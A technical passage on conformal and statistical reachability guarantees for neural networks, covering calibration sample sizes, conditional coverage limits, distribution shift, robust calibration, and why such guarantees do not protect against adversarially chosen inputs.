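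Exchangeability alone gives a weaker bound on the probability that the next score exceeds the threshold, given the calibration scores. With the second-largest of 8,000 scores as the threshold, this probability averages at most 2/8,001 over draws of the calibration set. Because it is never negative, it can exceed four times its average in at most a quarter of draws, so it is at most 0.001 in at least 75% of them. If the scores are independent, that figure rises to 99.7%.

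Shuffling samples doesn't remove a condition they share. Vovk notes that permuting his email collection made the messages exchangeable but not necessarily independent. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) finds no obvious correction to the rank that achieves for dependent data what the standard rule achieves for independent data. The analyst should draw a new wind for every flight. If she can't, she should reduce each batch of flights that share a wind to one score, such as the largest, and count batches instead of flights.

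### Two hundred certificates

The earlier figure of 55% for the joint confidence over the 200 photographs in Hashemi and colleagues' BiSeNet experiments relies on the calibrations being independent. Without that assumption, the union bound adds the 200 failure probabilities of 0.3% each to get 60%, so the joint confidence is at least 40%. This holds even if the analyst reuses the same random perturbations for every photograph.

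To raise the joint confidence to 0.99, she can set the failure probability for each calibration to 0.01/200, or 0.00005. This takes 12,501 runs per photograph with the second-largest score as the threshold, or 9,899 with the largest. Using the second-largest score adds about seven minutes per photograph for BiSeNet. The number of runs needed per photograph grows slowly with the number of photographs, so even a million photographs would need only 18,412 runs each with the largest score as the threshold.

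She could also keep the 8,000 runs and claim slightly less coverage. Regions with less than the target coverage usually miss it by a small margin, and 8,000 runs support a coverage of 0.9984 for all 200 photographs with joint confidence 0.99. For most purposes this seems the better choice, since it requires no extra computation and lowers the claimed coverage by only 0.06 percentage points.

The joint guarantee also matters to someone who looks at only one photograph, if they picked it because its result was good. An unusually small region is more likely than the others to miss its coverage target. When all 200 regions meet their targets, the selected one does too.

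### Calibrating again until the region is small

Drawing another calibration sample to get a smaller region invalidates the guarantee, much as choosing the rank after seeing the scores does.

In the toy network, suppose the centre is 0.5 and the threshold is the largest of 59 scores. An analyst wants a region no longer than 0.94 and redraws the samples until she gets one. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.94^59, or 2.6%, so she needs about 39 attempts on average. The region she keeps has at most 94% coverage, so her claim of 95% coverage is certainly false, even though each attempt alone had 95% confidence.

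If she limits herself to ten samples and keeps the smallest region, the confidence is 61%. She could restore the original confidence by allowing each of ten planned attempts a failure probability of 0.5%, which takes 104 runs per attempt. The same correction applies if she tries ten shapes on a single calibration sample and keeps the smallest region.

Pooling makes better use of the runs. If she decides in advance to draw 590 runs as one sample, she can use the 570th smallest score as the threshold and still have 95% confidence. The resulting region misses 3.6% of outputs on average, compared with 1.7% for the region from a single sample of 59, so it is usually smaller.

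### Inputs that a region misses together

A region can meet its coverage target and still miss every output from one part of the input set. Suppose a network takes the distance to an obstacle, uniformly distributed between 0 and 100 metres, and returns a braking command. The command is between 0 and 0.2 when the distance is above 2 metres, and it is 1 when the distance is shorter. The region from 0 to 0.2 has 98% coverage, which exceeds a 95% target, but it misses every case in which the obstacle is closer than 2 metres.

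If the score is the command itself and the threshold is the largest of 59 scores, the region misses all the close cases whenever none of them appears in the sample, which happens 30% of the time. With 336 runs and ten scores above the threshold, the region misses all the close cases unless more than ten appear, so it misses them all 92% of the time. The larger sample brings coverage nearer to its target, but the close cases have the highest scores and are therefore the first to be left out.

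Vovk measured a milder version with his spam classifier. At a 5% error level, the prediction sets missed the true label for 9.06% of spam and 3.64% of ordinary email. The error rate also varied with the inputs, from 6.70% for messages with few dollar signs to 2.86% for the rest.

Overall coverage limits how unevenly the misses can be spread across the input set. If a region misses a fraction 0.001 of all outputs, it can miss at most 5% of the outputs from any part of the input set that has probability 2%, since 0.001/0.02 = 0.05. It can miss every output from a part with probability below 0.001. These limits hold for all parts at once, including any that someone picks after seeing the region. For the braking network, establishing 99.9% overall coverage with 95% confidence takes 2,995 runs when the largest score is the threshold.

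*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) shows that this crude approach is essentially the best available in general. The paper considers methods that predict a random quantity from an input and guarantee 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least, say, 10% of the population. Without assumptions about the distribution, such a method can do essentially no better than one designed for 99.5% coverage overall.

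### Why sampling cannot cover every input

A stronger impossibility result applies to coverage at each individual input. Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, proved that if inputs have a continuous distribution, any method that guarantees such coverage for every possible distribution must return prediction sets of infinite length. Vovk adapted the result to classification, where each possible label must appear in the set with probability at least 1 − ε. Both proofs rely on the fact that a finite sample may contain no points from a small enough neighbourhood of a given input. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) cites this limit as background to the many recent attempts at weaker forms of conditional coverage.

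These theorems allow the output to be random for a given input, but a trained network returns one fixed output for each input. Once the analyst has computed a region, each input's output is either inside or outside it. A region that contains the outputs for all inputs is a deterministic reachable set.

Runs alone can't provide a useful region that covers the output at each input with probability at least 1 − ε over the calibration draw. Take any network f, any possible output v, and a part E of the input set so small that the m calibration runs almost certainly miss it. Let f′ be a network that agrees with f outside E but returns v somewhere inside it. ReLU networks can do this if their weights are large enough. The runs of f and f′ are almost always identical, so the method almost always computes the same region for both. To cover the input where f′ returns v, the region for f must also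 contain v with probability at least about 1 − ε. This holds for every possible v, so the region is useless.

The argument applies only to an analyst who knows the network only from its runs. A verifier that passes sets through the layers reads the weights, which distinguish f from f′. A known limit on how steeply the output can change would also rule out many networks like f′. If one input matters, the analyst can run the network on it.

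### Calibrating each cell separately

Coverage becomes more even if the analyst divides the input set into cells and calibrates a region for each. Lei and Wasserman call the resulting property local validity. She can achieve it because every cell has positive probability, so repeated samples can fall in it. She must fix the cells before calibration but may use the training sample to choose them.

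For the braking network, she could use one cell for distances below 2 metres and another for the rest. If she allots half of the permitted 5% failure probability to each cell, she needs 72 runs per cell. These 144 runs ensure 95% coverage in both cells with 95% confidence, whereas the approach through overall coverage took 2,995 runs. This reduction requires that she can draw inputs directly from the rare cell. If she had to rely on draws from W, she would need about 3,600 runs to collect 72 with close obstacles.

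The table shows the number of calibration samples needed for 95% coverage in every cell, with 95% confidence that the coverage holds in all cells at once. Each cell's threshold is the largest score in that cell.

| Cells | Runs per cell | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 59 |
| 2 | 72 | 144 |
| 10 | 104 | 1,040 |
| 100 | 149 | 14,900 |
| 1,000 | 194 | 194,000 |

Vovk calibrated his classifier separately for each label, which brought the error rates to 5.15% for spam and 5.10% for email. He advises against letting a typical category fall below about 100 examples.

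Cells can also overlap. Barber and colleagues compute a threshold for each cell and give every input the largest threshold among the cells that contain it. This works if the collection of cells is simple enough, but not if it includes, for example, every ball in a space with very many dimensions. The darkened photograph has 124,416 varying channels, so the version of their negative result for balls that requires coverage for all exchangeable data applies to any sample of up to 62,207 runs. A method that guaranteed coverage in every sufficiently probable ball would then do no better than raising the overall coverage.

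A regular grid is also infeasible there, since halving the range of every channel would create 2^124416 cells. The analyst has to choose a few cells that matter for the task, and coverage within each cell is again only an average. Some cells that matter may have almost no probability under W. For example, when the channels darken independently, an image that is close to its darkest everywhere almost never occurs. She can draw such images deliberately and calibrate a region for them, but she has to choose their distribution herself because W provides almost no examples.

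## When deployed inputs differ from the sampled ones

The guarantees so far assume that new inputs follow W. If they follow another distribution W′, the region stays the same but its coverage may be lower.

### How much coverage a shift can cost

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between their probabilities for any one event. The network's output falling in the region is one such event, so if the distance between W and W′ is ρ, a region with coverage 1 − ε under W has coverage of at least 1 − ε − ρ under W′.

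Coverage can fall by as much as ρ. In the earlier braking network example, obstacles are closer than 2 metres in 2% of cases, and the region from 0 to 0.2 misses all of them. If these cases make up 7% under W′ and nothing else changes, the total variation distance is 0.05 and coverage falls from 98% to 93%.

An analyst who knows ρ can compensate for the lost coverage by calibrating to 1 − ε + ρ under W. For 95% coverage under any shift of up to 0.02, she calibrates to 97%, which takes 99 runs instead of 59 at 95% confidence. The required sample grows without limit as ρ approaches ε. Once ρ reaches ε, no calibration can guarantee the target, because the region would need coverage of 100% or more under W. At BiSeNet's target of 0.999, a shift of 0.0009 multiplies the calibration sample by ten, and a shift of 0.001 makes the guarantee impossible.

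For images, a distance of 0.001 allows very little change in the input distribution. Let W be uniform over the box of darkened photographs with 124,416 varying channels, and let W′ be uniform over a box inside it with each side shorter by one part in a hundred million. The smaller box has 99.876% of the volume, so the distance between the two distributions is 0.00124, although nobody could tell the two sets of photographs apart.

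The analyst can instead use the distance between the two distributions of the score. By the data-processing inequality, this is at most the distance between the input distributions, because every event defined by the score is also an event defined by the input. In the photograph example, the score distributions probably differ far less than the input distributions do, but she has to run the network on inputs drawn from W′ to find out.

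### Drawing a new sample or reweighting the old one

If the user can sample from W′ and run the network, she doesn't need ρ. She can draw a new calibration sample from W′ and compute a new threshold, without changing the shape of the region. For BiSeNet, this takes 8,000 more runs, or about 12 minutes per photograph.

She can also prepare for several possible distributions by calibrating under each and keeping the largest threshold. The resulting region also reaches the target coverage under any mixture of them, because its coverage under a mixture is an average of its coverages under the individual distributions. To get 95% coverage under each of ten distributions with 95% joint confidence, she needs 104 runs per distribution, the same number she would need per cell for ten cells.

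When new runs are slow or expensive, the old ones may be reusable. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani et al., 2019) gives each calibration score a weight v(x), the density of the deployed distribution W′ at its input x divided by the density of the sampled distribution W at x. The new input is weighted the same way, and its score is treated as infinite. The threshold is the smallest score such that all scores up to and including it carry at least 1 − ε of the total weight.

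In the braking example, suppose that close obstacles make up 10% of cases under W′ instead of 2%. A close case then has a weight of 0.10/0.02 = 5, and any other case has a weight of 0.90/0.98 = 0.918. In a typical sample of 100 runs, the two close cases make up 10% of the total weight. A threshold of 0.2 would exclude them and give too little coverage, so the weighted rule raises it to 1, the command for close obstacles.

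Weighting requires the distribution of outputs for a given input to stay the same when the distribution of inputs changes, a situation called covariate shift. A fixed network always meets this condition. The analyst also has to know the density ratio, an assumption that *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) repeats. She knows it exactly if she has specified both W and W′.

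The weights make the sample less informative. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes this as a smaller effective sample size, which makes coverage more variable. A common estimate of that size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. By this measure, the 100 braking runs have an effective sample size of about 75. In high dimensions, every run in the sample can have a weight of zero. If W′ narrows the range of each of the photograph's 124,416 channels by 0.01%, only about one run in 253,000 falls in the smaller box and has a nonzero weight, so a sample of 8,000 runs would probably contain none.

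The weighted rule gives only a marginal guarantee. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, derives two-level guarantees for a version that omits the new input's weight and so has one threshold for all inputs. If the density ratio can be as high as 4, these guarantees require at least 1,100 runs to give a bounded region with 95% coverage and 95% confidence.

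A simpler method, which Pournaderi credits to Park and colleagues, needs fewer runs. If the density ratio never exceeds B, any event is at most B times as likely under W′ as under W. The analyst can therefore calibrate to a missed fraction of ε/B and ignore the weights. With B = 4, this takes 239 runs, though the region usually covers more than required. Drawing 59 fresh runs from W′ would give her the same guarantee and typically a smaller region.

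Pournaderi's bounds are more useful when the ratio is large for only a few inputs. In one example, a subgroup grows from 0.05% of the sampled population to 1% of the new one, so its members have a weight of about 21. A worst-case analysis treats the sample as if it were 21 times smaller. Pournaderi's analysis reduces this factor to about 5, because the subgroup is only 1% of the new population, well below the 5% of outputs that the region may miss.

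### Protecting against every nearby distribution

The operator of a quadcopter may have no probability density for the conditions it will meet, and no flights in those conditions to calibrate on. Robust conformal inference replaces the missing data with an assumption about how far the new distribution can be from the sampled one. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) choose a threshold that reaches the target coverage for every score distribution within a given divergence of the sampled one.

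The divergence is the average of f(v) under the sampled distribution, where v is the density ratio of the scores and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Taking f(v) = ½|v − 1| gives the total variation distance, and f(v) = ½(v − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence. A ball of radius ρ contains every distribution whose divergence is at most ρ.

Finding the worst distribution in the ball looks hard, but the problem involves only two probabilities. Suppose the region has coverage β under the sampled distribution and z under the new one. Of all the distributions with coverage z, the closest multiplies every probability inside the region by z/β and every probability outside it by (1 − z)/(1 − β). The lowest possible coverage g(β) is therefore the smallest z for which

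β · f(z/β) + (1 − β) · f((1 − z)/(1 − β)) ≤ ρ.

The analyst solves g(β) = 1 − ε for β and calibrates to β instead of 1 − ε. The binomial formula still gives the rank for the two-level guarantee, with β as the target.

For total variation, the left side is |z − β|, so g(β) = β − ρ and the earlier rule returns. For the chi-squared divergence, the result is

g(β) = β − √(2ρβ(1 − β)).

The paper prints this formula beside f(t) = (t − 1)², but it belongs to the version with the factor ½.

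For a target of 95% and a chi-squared radius of 0.01, the density ratio can have a standard deviation of up to about 0.14. Solving g(β) = 0.95 gives β = 0.973, and calibrating to that level takes 110 runs at 95% confidence, compared with 59 without the correction. Some distributions in this ball have a total variation distance of 0.07 from the sampled one. If the analyst knew only that distance, they could not guarantee the 95% target.

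The chi-squared ball allows a solution and the total variation ball does not, because only the chi-squared ball limits how much more likely rare outputs can become. Total variation allows all of the shifted probability to go to outputs that almost never occurred in calibration. At a target of 0.999 and the same chi-squared radius of 0.01, the missed fraction under W must be 0.0000455, about 22 times smaller than 0.001. For BiSeNet, this would raise the calibration sample from 8,000 to about 176,000 runs, which is slow but possible at four and a half hours per photograph.

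The weak point is that the calibration scores do not determine the radius. Cauchois and colleagues suggest estimating it from differences within the existing data. They look for slices of the input space where scores are high, find a threshold that keeps the target coverage on most large slices, and take the radius that corresponds to that threshold. They reason that future data may differ from present data about as much as parts of the present data differ from each other, but acknowledge that this is heuristic.

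An analyst who underestimates the radius still has a coverage guarantee, but a weaker one. For example, if the analyst calibrates to 97.3% for a radius of 0.01 and the true divergence is 0.04, coverage under the new distribution is at least 92.7%.

The method allows for any kind of change, whether in the inputs or in how outputs depend on them. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) argues that treating these two kinds of change separately can give smaller sets. The distinction matters here because only the inputs can change for a fixed network, while a physical system may also respond differently from its simulator. If W is continuous, neither kind of ball around it includes an adversary who always picks the same input, although *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) finds a connection for scores smoothed with noise.

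### A simulator that differs from the real system

*Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* applies the robust method to flowpipes. Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh calibrate on simulated trajectories but want the flowpipe to contain the trajectories of a real system. They assume that the simulated and real score distributions differ by at most ρ in total variation distance, and they calibrate to the target coverage plus ρ.

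In their experiments, the "real" system is the same simulator with stronger noise. For the quadcopter, they multiplied the noise variance by 1.8 in one test and 2.2 in another. For the unstable, time-reversed van der Pol oscillator from the earlier tests, they raised the noise's standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.1378. They fixed ρ beforehand, then estimated the actual distance between the scores from 300,000 trajectories to check that it was smaller than ρ.

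The table compares robust calibration with ordinary calibration at the same target. All coverages are for the "real" system, and each calibration used 10,000 simulated trajectories.

| | Quadcopter, first test | Quadcopter, second test | Van der Pol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target coverage | 80% | 70% | 77% |
| Assumed limit ρ | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.225 |
| Estimated distance | 0.1445 | 0.2395 | 0.2085 |
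| Coverage aimed for in simulation | 95% | 95% | 99.5% |
| Score within threshold, robust | 88.58% | 80.50% | 95.87% |
| Score within threshold, ordinary | 70.86% | 49.64% | 55.73% |
| Inside flowpipe, robust | 100% | 100% | 95.91% |
| Inside flowpipe, ordinary | 100% | 100% | 56.52% |

The van der Pol result is the clearest evidence for the correction. Without the correction, the flowpipe contains only 56.5% of trajectories, about 20 percentage points below the target. For the quadcopter, the flowpipes with and without the correction both contain all 10,000 test trajectories, so the correction made no measurable difference to coverage. The surrogate's reachable set was apparently so large that the size of the error box hardly mattered.

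The coverage targets are also low. With a shift of 0.225, no target above 77.5% can be guaranteed, and a flowpipe that may miss 23% of trajectories is of little use for safety.

The robust threshold is higher than it needs to be. For van der Pol, the share of scores within the ordinary threshold fell by 21 points, about as much as the estimated distance allows. The share within the robust threshold fell by less than 4 points, because few scores exceed it under either distribution. But the total variation rule allows for a drop of the full 22.5 points at every threshold.

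The paper does not report how much the correction enlarges the flowpipe, but a simple model gives a rough estimate. If the van der Pol score behaved like the larger of two independent, normally distributed errors, coverage on the "real" system would be 94% with the robust threshold and 54% with the ordinary one, close to the measured values. The robust error box would be about twice as wide as the ordinary one in every direction, and about 1.4 times as wide as a box calibrated to 77% coverage on the "real" system.

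The researchers' method of checking the distance would rarely work in practice, because anyone with 300,000 real trajectories could calibrate on them directly, without the simulator. For high targets, even that many trajectories could not confirm that the shift is small enough. At 95% confidence, an estimate of the real score distribution from 300,000 runs may be off by about 0.002 if it must hold at every threshold, but a 99.9% target allows only shifts below 0.001. Direct calibration would take 2,995 real runs for that target and 59 for a 95% target. The robust method is therefore for cases where even those runs are unobtainable, such as a vehicle that has not been built, and engineers must use their judgement to set the limit on the shift.

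Hashemi and colleagues used the same correction in 2025 for the car powertrain. They made the noise covariance 20% larger than in the simulator and used 0.04 as a limit on the total variation distance. For a target of 95%, the corrected threshold is the 9,902nd of 10,000 scores instead of the 9,501st. They plotted shifted trajectories against the flowpipe but did not report coverage. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) applies the same correction to trajectory predictors that monitor a system while it runs.

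### Calibrating only the prediction error

Changing the score can make a region less sensitive to a shift. Huang and colleagues consider a user who has data from a system running one controller but wants to verify another. The new controller sends the system to different states, so a region calibrated on the states may fail. They therefore calibrate only on the part of the motion that their model cannot predict.

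For a linear system, the method works as follows:

1. Fit a model by least squares that predicts the next state from the current state and the control input.
2. For each calibration trajectory, start the model at the true initial state, apply the inputs that the controller actually used, and record the prediction errors at all later steps.
3. Calibrate a threshold for the largest scaled error, as before, with the standard deviations of the training errors as widths.
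4. Pass the whole set of permitted initial states through the model, allowing every permitted input at each step, and inflate the resulting sets by the calibrated error.

The propagated sets contain the model's prediction for any initial state and controller within the permitted sets. Only the model's errors are handled probabilistically. In a linear system, each error is the sum of a noise term, which has the same distribution under every controller, and a term from inaccuracies in the fitted model, which can change with the controller.

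If the model's inaccuracies never change a score by more than r, raising the threshold by 2r gives a guarantee for every controller and every distribution of initial states. The margin is 2r because the calibration scores may have been too low by r and the score of a new trajectory may be too high by r. But computing r requires knowledge of the true system, and Huang and colleagues leave estimating it from data to future work.

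They tested the method on a system with five state variables over five time steps, without adding 2r. The noise was Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.01. They used 100 trajectories for training and 100 for calibration. For 95% coverage with 95% confidence, they set the threshold at the second-largest calibration score. In both samples, they drew initial states and inputs uniformly from the permitted sets.

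They compared it with two ways of calibrating on the states directly. The first measures how far the states lie from the propagated sets, and the second scales a box around the average state at each step. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 new trajectories that stayed inside the regions at every step, averaged over 20 calibrations.

| New trajectories | Prediction error | Distance from propagated sets | Box around average state |
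|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as in calibration | 100.00% | 98.2% | 97.7% |
| Initial states at the corners of the permitted set | 99.98% | 62.1% | 73.8% |
| Feedback controller | 100.00% | 97.0% | 83.0% |
| Corner start with constant extreme input | 100.00% | 66.7% | 11.3% |

Both direct methods meet the target on the original distribution but fall far below it in the last row. In that row, every trajectory starts at a corner and moves toward the edge of the propagated sets, where calibration trajectories rarely went. The first direct method still reaches 97.0% under the feedback controller, so one successful test with a new controller would be little evidence that the method will succeed with another.

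The share of prediction-error scores within the threshold stayed between 97.7% and 98.1% in all four rows, close to the theoretical average of 98.0%. This is strong evidence that the model error was negligible here. The sets' coverage is nearly 100% because they also allow for every permitted initial state and input. By the last step, their volume is about six times that of the direct methods' regions, equivalent to being 1.4 times as wide in each of the five dimensions.

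A deterministic method does not depend on any distribution, but it needs a known bound on the noise. Huang and colleagues gave one such method the true bound in two tests. Its sets were on average 2.6 times as large as those from their own method in the first test and 47 million times as large in the second, where uncertainty about the model compounded at each step.

The same reasoning applies to inflation for a single network. The surrogate's reachable set is valid for every input in I, so a new distribution over I can reduce coverage only by producing larger surrogate errors. An accurate surrogate both tightens the region and protects against distribution shifts. The plain box lacks this protection because its surrogate is a constant.

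For nonlinear systems, Huang and colleagues fit a separate local model at each time step. These models are accurate near the states that the training trajectories reached, but a new controller may take the system to other states. Their nonlinear test had no controller and no shift, so it doesn't show how well the method protects against a controller change in nonlinear systems. The method also assumes that the noise distribution stays the same. If a quadcopter meets stronger wind than in its calibration flights, the errors grow regardless of the controller, and the operator needs new calibration flights or a limit on how much the scores can shift.

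## Inputs chosen by an adversary

An attacker looks for the inputs that the network handles worst, whereas a change of weather or controller shifts the input distribution without regard to the network. Coverage limits how often inputs drawn at random from W produce outputs outside the region, but not how easily an attacker can find such inputs. In high dimensions, inputs that almost never occur at random can be very easy to find by searching, so an attacker may quickly find one whose output lies outside a region with 99.99% coverage.

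### Random and worst-case changes to a linear output

Suppose that a perturbation u changes one of the network's outputs by w·u, where w is a fixed vector of weights, and that u lies in a ball of radius r in d dimensions. The largest change is r‖w‖, which occurs when u has length r and points along w. If u is instead drawn uniformly from the ball, its length is still close to r when d is large, because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface. But its direction is unrelated to w, so on average only 1/d of its squared length comes from its component along w. A typical random change is therefore about r‖w‖/√d, or 1/√d of the worst case.

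Hashemi and colleagues perturbed whole CamVid photographs within balls of this kind. Each photograph has 720 × 960 × 3 = 2,073,600 channel values. The square root of this number is 1,440, so the worst perturbation moves a linear output 1,440 standard deviations from its unperturbed value. An interval calibrated on 8,000 runs extends only about 3.7 standard deviations, so it is certain to contain the output only for perturbations up to about r/390 in length.

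Suppose the difference between a pixel's road and sky logits is linear in the perturbation, and the road logit is higher by 10 standard deviations of that difference. A random perturbation reverses their order with a probability of about 8 × 10⁻²⁴, so calibration would certify the pixel. An attacker can reverse the order with a perturbation about 0.7% as long as the permitted maximum, because a perturbation of maximum length can shift the difference by 1,440 standard deviations.

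BiSeNet's region covers all the logits jointly, so its intervals are wider. In the darkening test, they were just under twice as wide as the range of the million further runs. If the logits were normally distributed, that would be about nine standard deviations on each side, still far less than the 611 that a linear logit could move.

### How an attacker finds the worst direction

Backpropagation, which computes gradients during training, also gives the gradient of an output with respect to the input. For a linear output this gradient is w, so an attacker who can read the weights finds the worst direction in one step. For a nonlinear network, attackers often use projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a small step along the gradient and moves the input back into the permitted set if it has left.

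An attacker who can only run the network can still do far better than random sampling. He draws 8,000 random perturbations, as the analyst does for calibration, and records how far each one moves the output. He then multiplies each perturbation by the movement it caused, sums the results and rescales the total to length r. Because the random directions are almost perpendicular to one another, their small contributions along w add up. For a linear output, the combined perturbation moves the output by about √8000 ≈ 89 standard deviations.

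The analyst can use the same calculation to check her region. Her calibration runs already contain the perturbations and outputs, so testing a given logit takes one more run of the network. If the output falls outside the region, she has found an input that the region doesn't account for. The method works less well if the network is strongly curved within the ball, because the contributions may then not be additive.

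### Random and gradient search on real networks

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) extended the √d comparison to nonlinear classifiers whose class boundaries are not too sharply curved. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) offers a rougher comparison on networks in current use. It reports the results of thirteen tools on a shared collection of networks and properties. For each property, a tool can return a proof that the property holds, a counterexample, or no answer.

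NNV looks for counterexamples by running the network on a fixed number of sampled inputs. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that serves as the organisers' baseline, searches with projected gradient descent (PGD). The table shows how many properties each of them refuted and the most that any tool refuted.

| Benchmark | Input values | Most by any tool | SuperSimple (gradient) | NNV (sampling) |
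|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 47 | 38 | 47 |
| safeNLP | 30 | 662 | 662 | 645 |
| CORA | 784 or 3,072 | 127 | 126 | 104 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 33 | 33 | 12 |
| TinyImageNet | 9,408 | 39 | 35 | 10 |

For networks with five inputs, sampling found every known counterexample and PGD missed some. On the two image benchmarks with the most inputs, PGD refuted 68 of 72 properties and sampling refuted 22. These results fit the linear calculation, but the comparison is not a controlled experiment because the tools differ in other ways, and NNV can also construct counterexamples through exact analysis.

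For the other 50 properties in those two benchmarks, counterexamples exist but NNV didn't find any. Some of these counterexamples may be so rare under a uniform distribution that a 99.9% probabilistic guarantee would still be true. But standard software can find such counterexamples, so a user would be wrong to read that guarantee as protection against attack.

A failed gradient attack doesn't prove safety either. SoundnessBench, another benchmark in the competition, includes counterexamples designed to be hard for PGD to find. SuperSimple refuted none of the benchmark's 60 properties, whereas α,β-CROWN refuted 45 with more elaborate methods.

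### Why the uncertified share barely rises with the radius

In the Cityscapes comparison with randomised smoothing, the calibrated box's uncertified share barely rose as the radius grew almost fivefold. The share was small throughout, probably because random perturbations are so weak. Even at the largest radius, 0.822, a random perturbation changes a typical input value of HRNetV2 by only 0.0003. If the values run from 0 to 1, this is less than a tenth of one step on the usual 255-step intensity scale.

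However, it doesn't explain why the uncertified share hardly grows. If the logits responded linearly, the box's intervals would widen in proportion to the radius and overlap at more pixels. If the gaps between the top two logits were also spread evenly near zero, the uncertified share would grow almost fivefold too, from 84 pixels per image to about 400. It grew only to 100. Most of the uncertified pixels might instead be near-exact ties, which rounding errors in the network's arithmetic can tip either way at any radius. This is an inference from the published percentages, and Hashemi and colleagues didn't test it.

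### Robust calibration does not reach the worst case

Robust conformal inference protects against every distribution within a chosen divergence of the sampled one, but choosing a larger divergence does not extend that protection to an attacker. The Kullback–Leibler divergence shows why. It is the average of ln v under the new distribution, where v is the density ratio, and it corresponds to f(v) = v ln v in the robust method.

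If outputs fall outside a region with probability p under W, an attacker can draw inputs from W and keep only those whose outputs fall outside. This multiplies the density of the kept inputs by 1/p and sets the density of all others to zero, so the divergence is ln(1/p). No attacker whose outputs always fall outside the region can have a smaller divergence. For a region with 99.999% coverage, p is 0.00001 and the divergence is about 11.5. Measuring the divergence between score distributions instead gives the same figure, because the score alone determines whether an output falls outside the region.

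The analyst could try to include this attacker by calibrating with a radius of 11.5. To guarantee 95% coverage for every distribution within that radius, she would need a region that misses about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰² of outputs under W, and calibrating it would take about 10¹⁰² runs. For BiSeNet's target of 99.9%, the region would have to miss less than 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰ of outputs.

Even these impossible samples wouldn't protect against every attacker. If the new region misses a fraction 2 × 10⁻¹⁰² of outputs, an attacker can use only the inputs that produce them. The attacker's distribution then has a divergence of about 234, far outside the radius of 11.5. The same happens at every finite radius if the region misses outputs with positive probability. Protection against every distribution on the input set therefore requires a deterministic reachable set.

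A finite radius can describe an attacker who controls only a small share of the inputs. Suppose the attacker chooses one photograph in a thousand and the others follow W. A region with 99.9% coverage under W then contains at least 99.8% of all outputs. This calculation counts every photograph the attacker chooses as a miss, so it gives no information about how the network behaves under attack.

### Where average-case guarantees are useful

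Much of the dispute over these guarantees comes from the word "adversarial". Hashemi and colleagues motivate their work by noting that adversarial inputs easily manipulate segmentation networks, and they define a robust pixel as one whose label stays the same under all permitted perturbations. But their guarantee applies to random draws from W. The million "adversarial examples" they used to check it are also random draws, so they test coverage well but security poorly.

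VeriVITAL's documentation more clearly describes the deterministic guarantee as worst-case and the conformal one as statistical. It also lists the need for a sampling distribution among the method's limitations.

For random disturbances, a statistical guarantee can be more useful than a worst-case one. Suppose a camera adds independent noise to each channel of a CamVid photograph, and the noise follows W. Raising a linear logit by even 1% of the worst-case increase would take a change of 14.4 standard deviations, which has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁷ per frame. A camera that records 30 frames per second for ten years produces only about 10¹⁰ frames, so a worst-case analysis could reject a network because of an input that this noise would almost certainly never produce.

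Wear and dirt may also differ greatly from independent noise, even though no adversary chooses them. A dimming lens darkens every channel together. If a linear logit has the same weight on every channel, uniform dimming is the worst direction, and the same total amount of independent noise would move the logit 1,440 times less. An engineer concerned about dimming should include it in W, because a guarantee for independent noise could be badly misleading.

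Hashemi and colleagues argue that their method offers strong assurances "in regions where deterministic methods are computationally intractable". This is a fair defence for their tests of segmentation networks under large perturbations, where two deterministic tools ran out of memory. For such problems, the choice may be between a statistical guarantee, an unsuccessful attack and no evidence.

A network's parameter count does not reliably predict whether a verifier can give a worst-case answer. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about eleven times as many as BiSeNet. Some of these properties allowed changes to one pixel, and others to all 150,528 input values. But a classifier returns one label per image, so each property involves far fewer outputs than a property of a segmentation mask.

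Tumlin and colleagues demonstrated NNV3's probabilistic mode on three properties that appear to come from the competition's YOLO benchmark. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of that benchmark's 72 properties, with an average time limit of five minutes each, and no tool found a counterexample to the other six. Worst-case answers were therefore available for most of the properties, in not much more time than the roughly two minutes NNV3 took for each statistical answer.

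When no worst-case proof is available, an analyst could calibrate on the results of an attack. Each attack would run PGD from a random input to maximise the score, and the final score would serve as one calibration score. If the threshold is the largest score from 59 independent attacks, then with 95% confidence the region contains at least 95% of the outputs that this attack produces. For BiSeNet, 59 attacks of 100 steps each would take about half an hour per photograph if a gradient step takes as long as three ordinary runs of the network. The guarantee applies only to that attack with fresh random starts, and a better attack could still find outputs outside the region.

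### Conformal answers in the verification competitions

NNV entered the 2025 and 2026 competitions with deterministic methods and a conformal option for larger networks and input sets. Its Python successor, n2v, entered in 2026 and also has a conformal option. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, an incorrect answer lost 150, and no answer scored zero. Returning a probabilistic answer therefore raises the expected score only if the chance of a penalty is below 10/160, or 6.25%.

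Coverage doesn't measure how likely another tool is to find a counterexample. A property may hold for 99.9% of random inputs and still fail on one that another tool is almost certain to find. The competition organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so when tools disagree, they accept a claimed violation only if it comes with a valid counterexample. An incorrect proof can therefore go unpenalised if no tool produces one.

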